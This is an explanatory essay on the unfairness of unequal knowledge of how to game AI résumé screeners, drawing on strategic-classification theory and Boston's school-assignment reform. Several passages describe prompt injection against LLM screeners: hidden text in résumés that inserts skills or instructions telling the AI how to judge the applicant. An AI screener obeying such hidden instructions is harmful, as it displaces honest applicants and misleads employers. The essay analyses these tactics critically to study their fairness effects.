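# Unequal knowledge of how to game AI screening as a fairness problem

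## How AI screeners can be gamed, and what the fairness complaint is

An AI screener is a system that scores, ranks or filters applications before a person reads them, or in place of a person. Employers use AI screeners on résumés, and some universities, funders and lenders use them on essays, grant proposals and loan files. Many of the newer systems use a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) says that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" filter and rank applicants with AI tools.

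People who know something about a rule that sorts them tend to change their data in response, and strategic classification is the study of decision rules when they do. Here, manipulation means changing an application so that the screener rates it higher although the applicant's qualifications are the same. The practice is older than LLM screening. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found concealed skills and job-related text in files from as early as 2019. The fairness problem arises because applicants who know how to manipulate a screener compete for the same places as applicants who don't.

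### From file to decision

A screener first extracts the text from the uploaded file. This text can differ from what a person sees on the page. For example, a file can contain hidden text, which software reads but a human reader does not see.

The screener then matches the text to criteria. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) examines a pipeline in which an LLM first rewrites each résumé and the job description into fixed fields such as role, skills and education. An encoder then turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, a·b / (|a||b|), which is closer to 1 the more alike the texts are. In Greenhouse's hiring software, the employer chooses and weights the criteria, and the software sorts candidates into categories from "Strong" to "Limited". An essay screener would use a marking scheme as its criteria,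 while a loan screener would use figures such as income and existing debt to estimate the chance of repayment.

An employer can also ask an LLM to judge applicants directly. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six ways of asking, including a yes-or-no recommendation, a score from 0 to 100 and a ranking of four candidates. The 0–100 scores tracked real differences in qualifications better than the yes-or-no answers did. For one software post, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a baseline résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time.

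The employer sets a cutoff, the score at or above which an applicant is accepted or moved to the next stage. A cutoff that suits one model may not suit another. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73. Near the cutoff, a small difference in score can change the decision. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International submitted identical CVs for identical legal posts on two commercial platforms. On one of them, Talenteria, the scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The testers later set a cutoff of 6 there, and candidates who scored below it were supposed to go into a "Reject" folder.

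Human review is supposed to be the last step in screening. According to Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide*, the company's product rejects nobody automatically and flags résumés it cannot read for a person to review. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on automated recruitment on 31 March 2026. The report drew on evidence from more than 30 employers, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026). But the ICO concluded in its *Key findings* that some employers may describe their tools as decision support when the tools make the decisions. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the vendor Eightfold allege in the *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* that lower-ranked candidates often drop out of consideration before anyone looks at their applications.

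### Correct and mistaken decisions

Suppose ten people apply for a job, four of them are qualified, and the screener advances the four highest scorers. The table lists the six highest scorers. The other four applicants are unqualified and score below 60.

| Applicant | Qualified? | Original score | Score if Finn inserts false skills | Score if Dev rewords a true skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 88 | 88 | 88 |
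| Ben | yes | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Erik | no | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Carla | yes | 71 | 71 (now rejected) | 71 (now rejected) |
| Dev | yes | 66 (rejected) | 66 (rejected) | 73 (now accepted) |
| Finn | no | 64 (rejected) | 73 (now accepted) | 64 (rejected) |

At the original scores, the screener accepts Ana, Ben and Carla, who are all qualified, so they are true positives. Erik, an unqualified applicant it also accepts, is a false positive. Dev, a qualified applicant it rejects, is a false negative. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the screener accepts, which here is three out of four.

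If Finn raises his score to 73 by inserting false skills, he becomes a second false positive and Carla becomes a second false negative. The true positive rate falls to two out of four. If Dev raises his score to 73 by rewording a skill he really has, Carla again loses her place, but the true positive rate stays at three out of four. An employer who watched only that rate would not notice that one qualified person had lost her chance because another knew which words to use.

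### From honest presentation to inserted instructions

An applicant at the honest end of the scale states true qualifications plainly. Favourable framing is a little further along. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on judging seniority from résumés, treats both favourable framing and embellishment as common practice. The next step is polishing with a writing tool, the AI model an applicant uses to draft or improve an application. Tailoring goes further, because the applicant rewrites the material to fit a particular advert.

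The most extreme way to game a screener is to hide text in a résumé. The hidden text can be inserted content, such as skills, experience or job requirements that raise a match score, or inserted instructions to the AI screener on how to judge the résumé. More than 90% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues detected were inserted content. They suspect that many screeners discard stray instructions when they break a résumé into fields.

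Truth and visibility vary separately along this scale. An embellished job title is false but visible, while hidden text can be true. This matters for how manipulation is defined.

An applicant might write "collaboration" where the advert says "teamwork". The job site Indeed warns employers that a résumé parser with only "teamwork" among its criteria may pass over such a candidate. If she changes the word, her score rises though her qualifications are the same. Under the definition, she has manipulated the screener, but she has deceived nobody and has corrected a false negative. Matching the advert's wording can also raise scores with LLM screeners. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models score AI-written cover letters and measured nineteen features of the writing. Closeness to the job advert raised scores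 far more than any other feature. In a reply to Privacy International, which the campaign group published as an annex, Talenteria's vendor denied any deliberate preference for AI-written CVs and instead mentioned heavy tailoring to the job description's wording (Talenteria, 2026, the vendor's own account).

An applicant who puts a skill he really has into hidden text has not lied about himself, and the screener may even reach a more accurate result. But the software is reading text that the recruiter cannot see, so she cannot question or discount it. Zhang and colleagues classify hidden text by whether it is relevant to hiring and deliberately concealed, without requiring that it be false. A requirement of falsity would be hard to apply, because once the software has extracted the text, a hidden skill looks the same as one listed openly.

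Both applicants manipulate the screener in the technical sense, but only the one who hides text deceives anyone. It seems best to keep the broad definition and treat blame separately, because the candidate who did not know to write "teamwork" still loses out when her rival's rewording was innocent.

### Knowledge, tools and risk

To game an AI screener, an applicant must know that a tactic exists, have the means to carry it out, and be able to bear the risk of being caught. An access gap is a difference between groups in any of these.

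Knowledge of how to game AI screeners spreads unevenly. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a 2025 New York Times report republished by Malaysia's The Star, reports that the practice of inserting instructions to the AI in resumes spread through TikTok videos and Reddit forums. Many applicants lack the background to use such advice. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO wrote that its focus groups suggested jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI.

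AI writing tools differ in quality as well as price. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, letters from two small models that run free on a laptop did worst once the screeners also saw the CV. The researchers take these models to represent what applicants without a paid subscription would use. That is debatable, because the big AI companies also offer free chatbots and running a model at home takes some skill. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tools differ in quality than that poorer applicants get the worse ones.

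The risk of being caught gets less attention, and it may matter most for hidden text. One recruiter in The Star's article finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. A graduate who got a job after using an inserted instruction spoke to the reporter only anonymously, because her employer did not know about it. Someone who needs a particular job, or whose field is small enough for recruiters to talk to each other, has more to lose from the same tactic than someone with several offers.

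Measures to close an access gap tend to address only part of it. Publishing the criteria lets more applicants know what the screener looks for. Under the two-ticket scheme, the employer scores each résumé both as submitted and as rewritten by the employer's own AI model, then counts the higher score. This addresses the difference in applicants' tools. Neither measure changes what happens to an applicant caught using hidden text.

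### The complaint in four premises

The fairness complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Screeners respond to features that carry no information about merit.
2. The ability to supply those features is unequal.
3. Places are scarce, so one applicant's gain is another's loss.
4. The loser has done nothing that justifies the loss.

If all of this is true, some people lose places for reasons unconnected with their merit or their conduct.

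Castleman and colleagues give a test of whether a screener responds to merit alone. They divide a candidate's attributes into those that are relevant to the job and those that aren't. A valid screener must prefer a candidate who has every relevant attribute a rival has and at least one more, and must be indifferent between candidates whose relevant attributes are identical. A manipulation, by definition, leaves an applicant's relevant attributes unchanged, so a valid screener would give the applicant the same score before and after it.

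Real screeners respond to merit, but also to other things. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs. But Privacy International found that both commercial platforms scored ChatGPT-written CVs above human-written ones, even when the ChatGPT CV had an unfilled placeholder instead of a degree. The test was small and covered two kinds of job, and ChatGPT had worked from the job description, so keyword matching may explain the result. Further evidence comes from experiments with hidden text, from AI marking of essays and proposals, and from research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equivalent text by people or other models. Random variation like that shown by Talenteria is also a fault, but it doesn't support the fairness complaint because applicants can't produce it on purpose.

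A polished cover letter was once a fair sign of merit. Signalling theory, from labour economics, holds that a good letter is credible evidence of ability because only able workers find writing one worth the effort. Pagan and colleagues argue that generative AI has removed most of that effort. They cite Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com, in which losing this signal led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

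It is easier to argue that access is unequal than to measure it. Boston dropped a school assignment rule that rewarded strategic parents, and theorists have modelled two groups who face the same cutoff when it is harder for one group to reach. There is little direct evidence from hiring. In one of their datasets, Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in 1.26% of résumés from people with master's degrees and 1.07% from people with bachelor's degrees, but we can infer little about income or knowledge from this small difference. Disclosure laws and experiments on publishing a lender's criteria are also relevant, because both change who knows what.

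Job applicants compete for limited openings. One company in the ICO's report receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places. Some screeners also rank applicants against each other. The prompt in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) has the model rank ten résumés with no ties, so one applicant can rise only if another falls. Pagan and colleagues estimated how many strong candidates lose out when every applicant uses AI. In their worst pairing of writing tools, weaker candidates displaced 1.8 of 25 strong ones, in addition to those displaced by ordinary scoring noise. Loans are different, because a lender can approve everyone above a fixed cutoff. A borrower who games the score then harms others only indirectly, for instance if defaults lead the lender to raise its rates.

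Whether the losing applicant has done anything to justify the loss depends on the tactic. Employers openly invite applicants to tailor their résumés, so one could say that a candidate who doesn't bother has neglected part of the task. Employers don't invite applicants to hide text in a résumé, and a candidate who refrains from it loses by being honest. Fame Razak, a consultant who tried the tactic, said in The Star's article that if recruiters may use AI to screen CVs, "then surely it's OK for me". That may be a fair answer to the recruiter, but it doesn't justify the tactic to the other applicants, who did not choose the screener either. They also seldom find out what happened. An interviewer can catch a weak candidate whom the screener let through, as Pagan and colleagues point out, but a strong candidate whom it rejected never reaches the interview.

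### How this differs from bias by race or sex

A model with demographic bias marks candidates down for signs that they belong to a particular group. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites a 2018 case in which an Amazon model had learned to downgrade résumés that contained the word "women's". The complaint about gaming applies even to a model whose scores don't depend at all on who the applicant is.

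Auditors often test for demographic bias by changing the name on a résumé but not the qualifications. Roy and colleagues did this with Indian surnames and found no significant overall effect, while Castleman and colleagues found different selection rates between groups, sometimes in favour of historically marginalised candidates. Such a test cannot detect an advantage that comes from the writing, because the writing hardly changes. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that people can mistake a screener for fair when it looks neutral only because it fails to evaluate anyone meaningfully. A program that counted the advert's keywords would pass a name-swap test and still favour applicants who had learned to supply them. The law may not help applicants with weaker writing tools either, because, as Pagan and colleagues note, they are not a legally protected group, even if they tend to be poorer.

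Unequal access to gaming tactics also creates a demographic gap when one group has more access than another. Suppose a screener ignores sex but adds five points for a tactic that 30% of men and 10% of women use. Among equally qualified applicants who would otherwise fall just below the cutoff, a larger share of the men than of the women will get through. Access can also narrow a demographic gap. The bias audits that Greenhouse commissions cover English proficiency, and an applicant writing in her second language may lose points for phrasing that has no bearing on the job. A writing tool removes that handicap, so an employer who banned such tools to make access more equal could widen the demographic gap.

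## Boston's school lottery: a rule dropped because it rewarded strategic parents

In 2005 Boston's public schools dropped their rule for assigning places, largely because it favoured parents who knew how to game it. The rule involved no AI and no judgement of merit, so it is easier to trace how one family's knowledge could deprive another of a place than to trace the same kind of effect in hiring.

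### How the old rule worked

Boston had more than 60,000 pupils in almost 140 schools. The district adopted the rule in 1999, when it stopped using race in assignment, according to *The Boston Public School Match* by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues. Families with a child entering kindergarten or certain later grades ranked up to five schools. Each school gave priority first to children already guaranteed a place, then to those with a sibling there, and then, for half of the seats, to those who lived within walking distance. A random lottery number broke ties.

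The district first assigned each school's seats, in priority order, to the children who had listed that school first, and those places were final. It then offered any remaining seats to unplaced children who had listed the school second, and so on down the lists. A child who got none of their listed schools usually went to the nearest school with space.

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and the families of Ann, Ben and Cem all prefer A to B to C. Cem has priority at A and Ann has priority at B. If all three families list the schools honestly, Cem gets A, Ann gets B in the second step and Ben gets C. But Ben's parents realise he won't get into A, so they list B first. Nobody else does, so he gets the seat in the first step. Ann's parents listed A first, so B is already full when she is considered for it, and she gets C despite having priority over Ben at B. She would have got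 B if her parents had also listed it first.

### What parents knew

The district's own school guide hinted at the tactic by advising parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" (the guide's quotation marks) to consider less popular schools. According to the minutes of an October 2003 meeting, the West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer group, recommended either putting an undersubscribed school first, or putting a popular school first and a "safe" one second. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reproduces emails in which members tried to work out how many younger siblings would enter one school and how many families planned to list it first.

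The economists could not see families' true preferences, so they looked for a mistake that would hurt a family whatever it preferred. They call a school overdemanded if more families list it first than it has seats. Such a school fills up in the first step, so listing it second is pointless. Many parents seem to have known this about the Lyndon, an elementary school with 50 seats, which 151 families listed first and only 45 listed second. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats and 618 families who listed it first, yet another 536 listed it second and had no chance of getting in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues note that parents interested in citywide schools had no neighbourhood group to help them.

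Of the 15,135 pupils in the study, 2,910 (19%) had two overdemanded schools at the top of their lists. Of these, 782 (27%) got none of their choices, compared with between 5% and 9% of all applicants, depending on the grade. This ranking mistake did not cause all of those failures. Only 63 of the 782 would have got a listed school by deleting their second choice. That is a minimum, because 308 would have got one by deleting their first choice instead, though some of them may have thought that choice worth the gamble. The data clearly show that some families played the rule well and others badly, but the total harm is uncertain.

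### Why the district changed the rule

Under the old system, about 80% of pupils got the school they had listed first. This made the system look successful, but many parents had listed a school because they expected to get it. District staff at first doubted that parents did this. The economists asked them which elementary school was the most popular, and they named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family listed it first, the staff said of course not, because you couldn't get into the Lyndon without priority.

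That meeting took place in October 2003, after a *Boston Globe* story about research by Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), who had argued that rules like Boston's force families to play "very complicated admissions games". In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a new rule, mainly because it would let families list their true choices without hurting their chances. He also wrote that the change "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategize badly or not at all. The district had practical reasons as well, since it wanted to give parents simple advice and learn which schools they really preferred. The School Committee voted for the new rule that July.

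At a public hearing in June, a parent who had been through the process twelve times with four children described having to tell other families, "don't make your first choice your first choice". The parent thought the old rule angered families who worked it out and was crueller to those who didn't.

The new rule, deferred acceptance, comes from a 1962 paper by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. It works as follows:

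1. Each child applies to the first school on his or her list.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected child applies to the next school on the list. The school compares new applicants with those it already holds, and may reject a child it held earlier.
4. The places become final when no child with schools left to try is without a place.

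If Ann, Ben and Cem rank the schools honestly, they all apply to school A first, and it tentatively accepts Cem. Ann and Ben then apply to school B, which tentatively accepts Ann because she has priority there, and Ben gets school C. If Ben lists B first instead, he keeps the seat only until Ann applies, and he still ends up at C.

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, which means that no family can get its child into a school it likes better by misreporting its preferences, whatever lists the other families submit. This holds fully only if families can list as many schools as they wish.

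When the economists ran the old lists through the new rule, the share of elementary pupils who got their first listed school fell from 77.9% to 73.7%. This made the change harder to defend politically, because an official who judged the two rules by that number would have kept the old one.

### Sincere families lose their priority

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, tested the district's fairness argument with a mathematical model. In the model, sincere families list their true preferences, while sophisticated families submit whatever list gets them the best result, given what everyone else submits. The lists are in equilibrium when no sophisticated family could do better by changing its own.

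Pathak and Sönmez proved as their main result that the equilibrium outcomes of the old rule are exactly the stable assignments of a school system with rewritten priorities. An assignment is stable if no child would prefer a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Under the rewritten priorities, all sophisticated children come first at each school, along with the sincere children whose first choice is that school. Next come the sincere children for whom it is the second choice, then those for whom it is the third, and so on. The district's own priorities only determine the order within each group.

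In the example, Ann's parents honestly rank A first and B second, so Ben moves ahead of her at B even though the district gave her priority there.

Sophisticated families do at least as well under the old rule as under deferred acceptance, provided they settle on the equilibrium that suits them best. Pathak and Sönmez suggest that this may explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group opposed the change and asked for more resources to help parents choose. They also found that a sincere family that becomes sophisticated does at least as well as before, but the families that were already sophisticated do no better, so they have no selfish reason to teach others.

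### Is strategic skill a kind of merit?

Parents who studied the system arguably earned their advantage through work. One parent said at a 2004 hearing that officials spoke "as if strategizing is a dirty word" and were taking away what little power parents had. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009) quote the remark with some sympathy in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*.

But the district based its priorities on siblings and distance, and did not set out to reward parents for research. The child who lost a place had not been lazy. The research also did not create any more good places. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda consider a simple case in which all families prefer the schools in the same order, strategic families have full information, and no two children tie for priority. They prove that if a naive family becomes strategic, no other family gains, and if that family gains,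 at least one other loses.

Parents also had unequal chances to make the effort, and rewarding effort is harder to defend when some people don't know that it could help. *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance* (Terrier, Pathak and Ren, 2025) reports that in Barcelona, which used a similar rule, the share of strategic parents rose with education. It also cites a survey in England in which mothers with a degree were three times as likely as mothers without qualifications to use formal sources on admission criteria and oversubscription.

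The merit objection is stronger in hiring, because some jobs do require a talent for working out how a system ranks things. An employer who wants this talent can make it a criterion and test every applicant for it. A screener that can be gamed tests it only among applicants who have heard of the tactic and are willing to use it, and gives them the same advantage when they apply for jobs where the talent is useless.

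### Did the old rule help some naive families?

The second, more serious objection is that the old rule may benefit people who strategize badly, as Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda conclude in the 2011 version of their paper. Their argument depends on families tending to agree on which schools are good and on many children having equal priority, both of which are common in school choice. Deferred acceptance breaks ties in priority by lottery, regardless of how much each family cares about the difference between two schools. Under the old rule, a family that would be fairly happy with the second-best school can list it first and leave the best one to others.

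Suppose three children compete for three schools with one seat each, and nobody has priority. Two of them value the best school at 0.8 and the second-best at 0.2, while the third values them at 0.6 and 0.4. All three value the worst school at zero. Under deferred acceptance, each child has an equal chance of each school, which is worth 1/3 on average. Under the old rule, the third child lists the second-best school first and gets it, which is worth 0.4. The other two each have an even chance of the best or the worst school, which is also worth 0.4 on average, so all three are better off under the old rule, at least before the draw.

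Naive families can share in this gain. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda double the example to six children and two seats per school, with one naive and one strategic child for each set of values. Only the strategic child who least minds the second-best school avoids the best one, so each naive child's chance of the best school rises from 33% to 40%, while their chance of the second-best falls from 33% to 20%. The expected payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.36 for the two naive children who care most about the best school and falls slightly, to 0.32, for the third.

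There is evidence of a similar effect in England, which banned this kind of rule from 2008. Terrier and colleagues compared the 16 local authorities that had to switch to deferred acceptance with 49 that already used it. Before the ban, pupils eligible for free school meals went to schools that scored 10.4 percentage points lower than other pupils' schools on a measure of how much a school contributes to exam success. The ban widened this gap by 0.8 points, and the poorer pupils lost places at selective schools. Terrier and colleagues suggest that better-off parents had cautiously avoided the most sought-after schools until the new system made it safe to list their true preferences. The ban did not widen the gap in pupils' own attainment three years later. Selective schools admit by entrance test, which favours better-off children, so a district without such schools might see a smaller effect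 or none.

These findings show that the fairness argument can't rest on the claim that a strategy-proof rule must give disadvantaged families better schools. Theory doesn't guarantee this either. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large school systems with many ties, many sincere and many sophisticated students can prefer either rule. A narrower argument survives, which is that under deferred acceptance a family's result doesn't depend on whether it has learned to misstate its preferences. Ann has a complaint about losing B to Ben even if honest families do slightly better on average, because other families' gains don't compensate her. It seems right to treat the English result as a drawback of the reform, and perhaps as a reason to reserve places for poorer pupils, but not as a reason to make honesty risky again.

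The gain to naive families also has no close parallel in AI screening. Ben's parents had to give up trying for A to secure B, and when many families do this, the best schools become easier for others to get into. An applicant who games a résumé screener usually gives up nothing and can do the same at every employer. Where places are scarce, as the fairness complaint assumes, that applicant takes a place without freeing another.

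### Why free text is different

An employer whose screener must judge quality from free text cannot make it strategy-proof the way Boston did with its school lottery. Boston's priorities depended on siblings, addresses and lottery numbers, which a family could not change by what it wrote on its list. Under the old rule, the order of the list also changed a child's effective priority, and deferred acceptance removed that link. In free-text screening, the text is the evidence of quality, so an employer cannot cut the link between text and score and still judge from the text. Suppose an unqualified applicant could submit the same text as a qualified one. Honesty would be the unqualified applicant's best policy only if their honest text scored at least as high as the borrowed text. The screener then could not score the qualified applicant higher, which was its purpose. A pure lottery is trivially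 strategy-proof, as Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda remark, but the employer would learn nothing about quality from it. Licences and supervised tests are closer to Boston's priorities, because applicants cannot improve them by rewriting an application.

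## A model of two groups facing one cutoff

An employer that screens free text can't stop applicants from adapting to the screener, but it can set its cutoff to allow for this. If everyone can add one point to their score, the employer can add one point to the cutoff and accept the same people as before. But if some applicants can add more points than others, no single cutoff is right for everyone, and the mistakes favour the people who find gaming easier.

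### A rule, a response and a mistake

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model. Its example is a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do better, so the school might use the number of books at home as a criterion. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

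The model has three steps:

1. The screener publishes a rule that accepts some applications and rejects others, and commits to it.
2. An applicant whose true features are x sees the rule and may submit altered features y at a cost c(x, y). She chooses the y for which the value of the decision minus the cost is highest.
3. The screener decides on the basis of y, but its decision is correct only if it is the right one for x.

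A rational applicant therefore alters her application only if this turns a rejection into an acceptance, and if acceptance is worth more to her than the effort or money it takes. People already above the cutoff and people too far below to reach it change nothing. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, but the mathematics is the same for lies.

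"Strategic Classification" gives an algorithm that, for a broad class of costs of gaming, learns from examples a rule almost as accurate as any rule can be against applicants who game it. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the algorithm beat a standard classifier even when the spammers' costs had been misjudged and there was only a little gaming. However, the accuracy guarantee assumes that everyone faces the same costs.

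### When one group games more cheaply

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, group A can always raise its features at a cost no higher than group B's, and the screener must use one rule for both. Cost includes time, information and connections as well as money, and it also reflects how much a given expense hurts the person who pays it. The groups don't have to be demographic. Group B could be people who have never heard of a tactic, or people whose conscience makes them reluctant to use it.

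Suppose that skill is spread evenly from 0 to 10, that an applicant needs a skill of 6 to be qualified, and that acceptance is worth 1. Without gaming, each applicant's score equals their skill. Members of group A give up 1/3 for each point they add by gaming, so they will add at most 3 points. Members of group B give up 1 per point, so they will add at most 1 point.

| Cutoff | Lowest skill accepted in A | Lowest skill accepted in B | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B |
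|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 30% of A are unqualified but get in | 10% of B are unqualified but get in |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 20% of A are unqualified but get in | none |
| 8 | 5 | 7 | 10% of A are unqualified but get in | 10% of B are qualified but rejected |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | none | 20% of B are qualified but rejected |

Since 40% of each group is qualified, the last figure means that a cutoff of 9 rejects half of group B's qualified members. Group B's true positive rate is then 50%, while group A's is 100% at every cutoff in the table.

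A cutoff of 6 is the worst choice in the table, though it would be perfect if nobody gamed the screener. If the groups are the same size, the screener misjudges 20% of all applicants at 6 and 10% at 7, 8 or 9. An employer who only counted mistakes would have no preference among 7, 8 and 9, but the choice matters a great deal to group B. Hu and colleagues prove that this indifference holds in general when skills are evenly spread, the groups are equal in size, both kinds of mistake are equally bad and each extra point is as hard to gain as the last.

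If group A is larger, the employer makes the fewest mistakes with a cutoff of 9, because that cutoff suits A. An employer who worries more about hiring unqualified people will also prefer 9, while one who worries more about missing qualified people will prefer 7.

The number of places can also determine the cutoff. Suppose there are as many places as qualified applicants, so the employer can accept 40% of the total. A cutoff of 8 fills those places, with the screener accepting 50% of A and 30% of B. Every unqualified member of A who gets in then takes the place of a qualified member of B. The fairness complaint is about this displacement, which happens even though the two groups are equally skilled and the screener doesn't know who belongs to which.

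### The general result

In general, let τ be the skill at which a person counts as qualified, and let c(y) − c(x) be the cost of moving from x to y. The highest score a person at τ can reach is the σ at which c(σ) = c(τ) + 1. This σ is the perfect cutoff for that person's group, because everyone above τ can reach it and nobody below τ can. In the example, it is 9 for group A and 7 for group B.

Hu and colleagues prove that a sensible screener always chooses a cutoff between the two that would each classify one group perfectly, however it weighs false acceptances against false rejections. A screener with a cutoff below that range could raise it and accept fewer unqualified people without losing any qualified ones. A screener with a cutoff above the range could lower it and accept more qualified people without accepting any more unqualified ones. Within the range, all false acceptances are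 in group A and all false rejections are in group B.

The result also holds when a screener weighs many features, if costs are linear. Applicants then put all their effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. The result still holds if the line between qualified and unqualified is lower for group B, a case Hu and colleagues include because a disadvantaged applicant's test score may understate her ability.

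A cutoff of 9 for group A and 7 for group B would eliminate every mistake in the example, but the employer would have to know who belongs to which group. The law may also forbid separate cutoffs where the groups differ by race or sex. If the groups differ in their knowledge of a tactic, the employer can't see who has it.

### How a subsidy can hurt the people it is meant to help

If gaming is too hard for group B, an employer might make it easier by paying for CV coaching or a better writing tool for disadvantaged applicants. Hu and colleagues prove that this kind of subsidy can benefit the employer while leaving some people in both groups worse off and nobody in either group better off.

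The reason is that the employer will raise the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff in the example is 7 and the employer starts paying half of group B's costs. Members of B can now afford 2 points, so unqualified people with a skill of 5 would get in at a cutoff of 7. The perfect cutoff for B rises to 8, and no sensible employer will set a lower one. At 8, the screener still accepts everyone in B with a skill of 6 or more. But a person with a skill of 7, who used to get in without adding points, must now pay 1/2 to add one. A person with a skill of 6 still pays 1, because she needs twice as many points at half the price, so nobody in B has gained. In group A, people with skills between 4 and 5 lose places they should never have had, and everyone who still needs to game the screener pays more.

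In an example from Hu and colleagues, the employer chooses both the cutoff and the size of the subsidy, and counts the subsidy as an expense. Features run from 0 to 1, and costs are nonlinear. Without a subsidy, the employer sets the cutoff at 0.398, which is perfect for group B but wrongly accepts 12.8% of group A. The perfect cutoff for A, 0.546, would be slightly worse because it would wrongly reject 13% of B. Paying 44% of B's costs lowers that figure to 4.8%, which is enough for the employer to prefer the subsidy and the higher cutoff. The 4.8% of B who are now wrongly rejected were accepted before the subsidy. The members of B who still get in pay more than they did, even after the employer's contribution. For someone at 0.35, the cost rises from 0.47 to 0.99.

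This result shows that a subsidy can do harm, but not how often it does. In the simple example, a subsidy would help group B if the cutoff had been 9 from the start, because it would let more of the group's qualified members reach the cutoff. Hu and colleagues also say that an employer can avoid the harm by continuing to classify people as it did before the subsidy. In practice, it matters whether the cutoff changes, because free help with applications is much less useful if the employer responds by demanding better ones. The two-ticket scheme is based on a version of this model adapted to AI rewriting.

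Gaming can even hurt the group that is good at it. If nobody could game the screener, a cutoff of 6 would accept the best 40% of each group, so the average applicant would gain 0.40. At a cutoff of 8 with gaming, half of group A gets in, but its members spend an average of 0.15 on extra points, which leaves an average gain of 0.35. The average for group B is 0.25. Both groups would therefore do better on average without gaming, and so would the employer, who would make no mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but gaming doesn't always hurt the group that is good at it. At a cutoff of 7, group A gains an average of 0.45, which is more than it would gain without gaming.

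### What qualified people have to pay

Error rates leave out the burden that even successful applicants bear, so they can hide a difference between the groups. At a cutoff of 8, a person with a skill of 7 is qualified but must still add a point to be accepted. In group A, the burden of adding it is 1/3, so she keeps most of the benefit of acceptance. In group B, the burden is 1, which equals the entire benefit.

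Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the social burden, the average cost qualified people would have to incur to be accepted. The social gap is the difference in this burden between two groups. They prove that any cutoff more accurate than the one that ignores gaming increases the social burden. They also prove that if group B's costs are a fixed multiple of group A's and the qualified members of both groups have the same features, raising the cutoff never narrows the gap and usually widens it.

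In the example, the burden is zero at a cutoff of 6, because qualified people don't need to do anything. At 7, it is 0.04 in group A and 0.125 in group B. At 9, it is 0.375 and 1.125. Raising the cutoff from 6 to 7 halves the mistakes, so it may well be worth the burden. Raising it from 7 to 9 makes the burden nine times as heavy and doesn't reduce mistakes when the groups are equal in size. An employer who cared even slightly about applicants would choose 7.

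The social burden includes effort that nobody makes. A member of B with a skill of 6 would need 3 units of effort to reach a cutoff of 9, so she gives up, but the measure still counts those 3 units. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) prefer to count only the effort that qualified people actually make. By that measure, group A is worse off at a cutoff of 9, at 0.375 per qualified person against 0.125 in B, because most of B's qualified members have either given up or don't need to game. This measure is reasonable for wasted effort but poor for unfairness, since a group's figure can be low because its members are shut out.

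Milli and colleagues also applied their measure to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If a lender raises its cutoff to guard against gaming, creditworthy black applicants will therefore need to raise their scores by more, on average, to reach it, even if gaining a point is equally hard for everyone. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed how hard they are to raise, so the analysis shows how a gap could grow but doesn't measure its size.

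### When effort improves the applicant

So far, the extra points have been worthless to the employer. But an applicant who learns that a job requires statistics may take a statistics course, raising both her score and her skill. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a scoring rule can make people choose this sort of effort over gaming.

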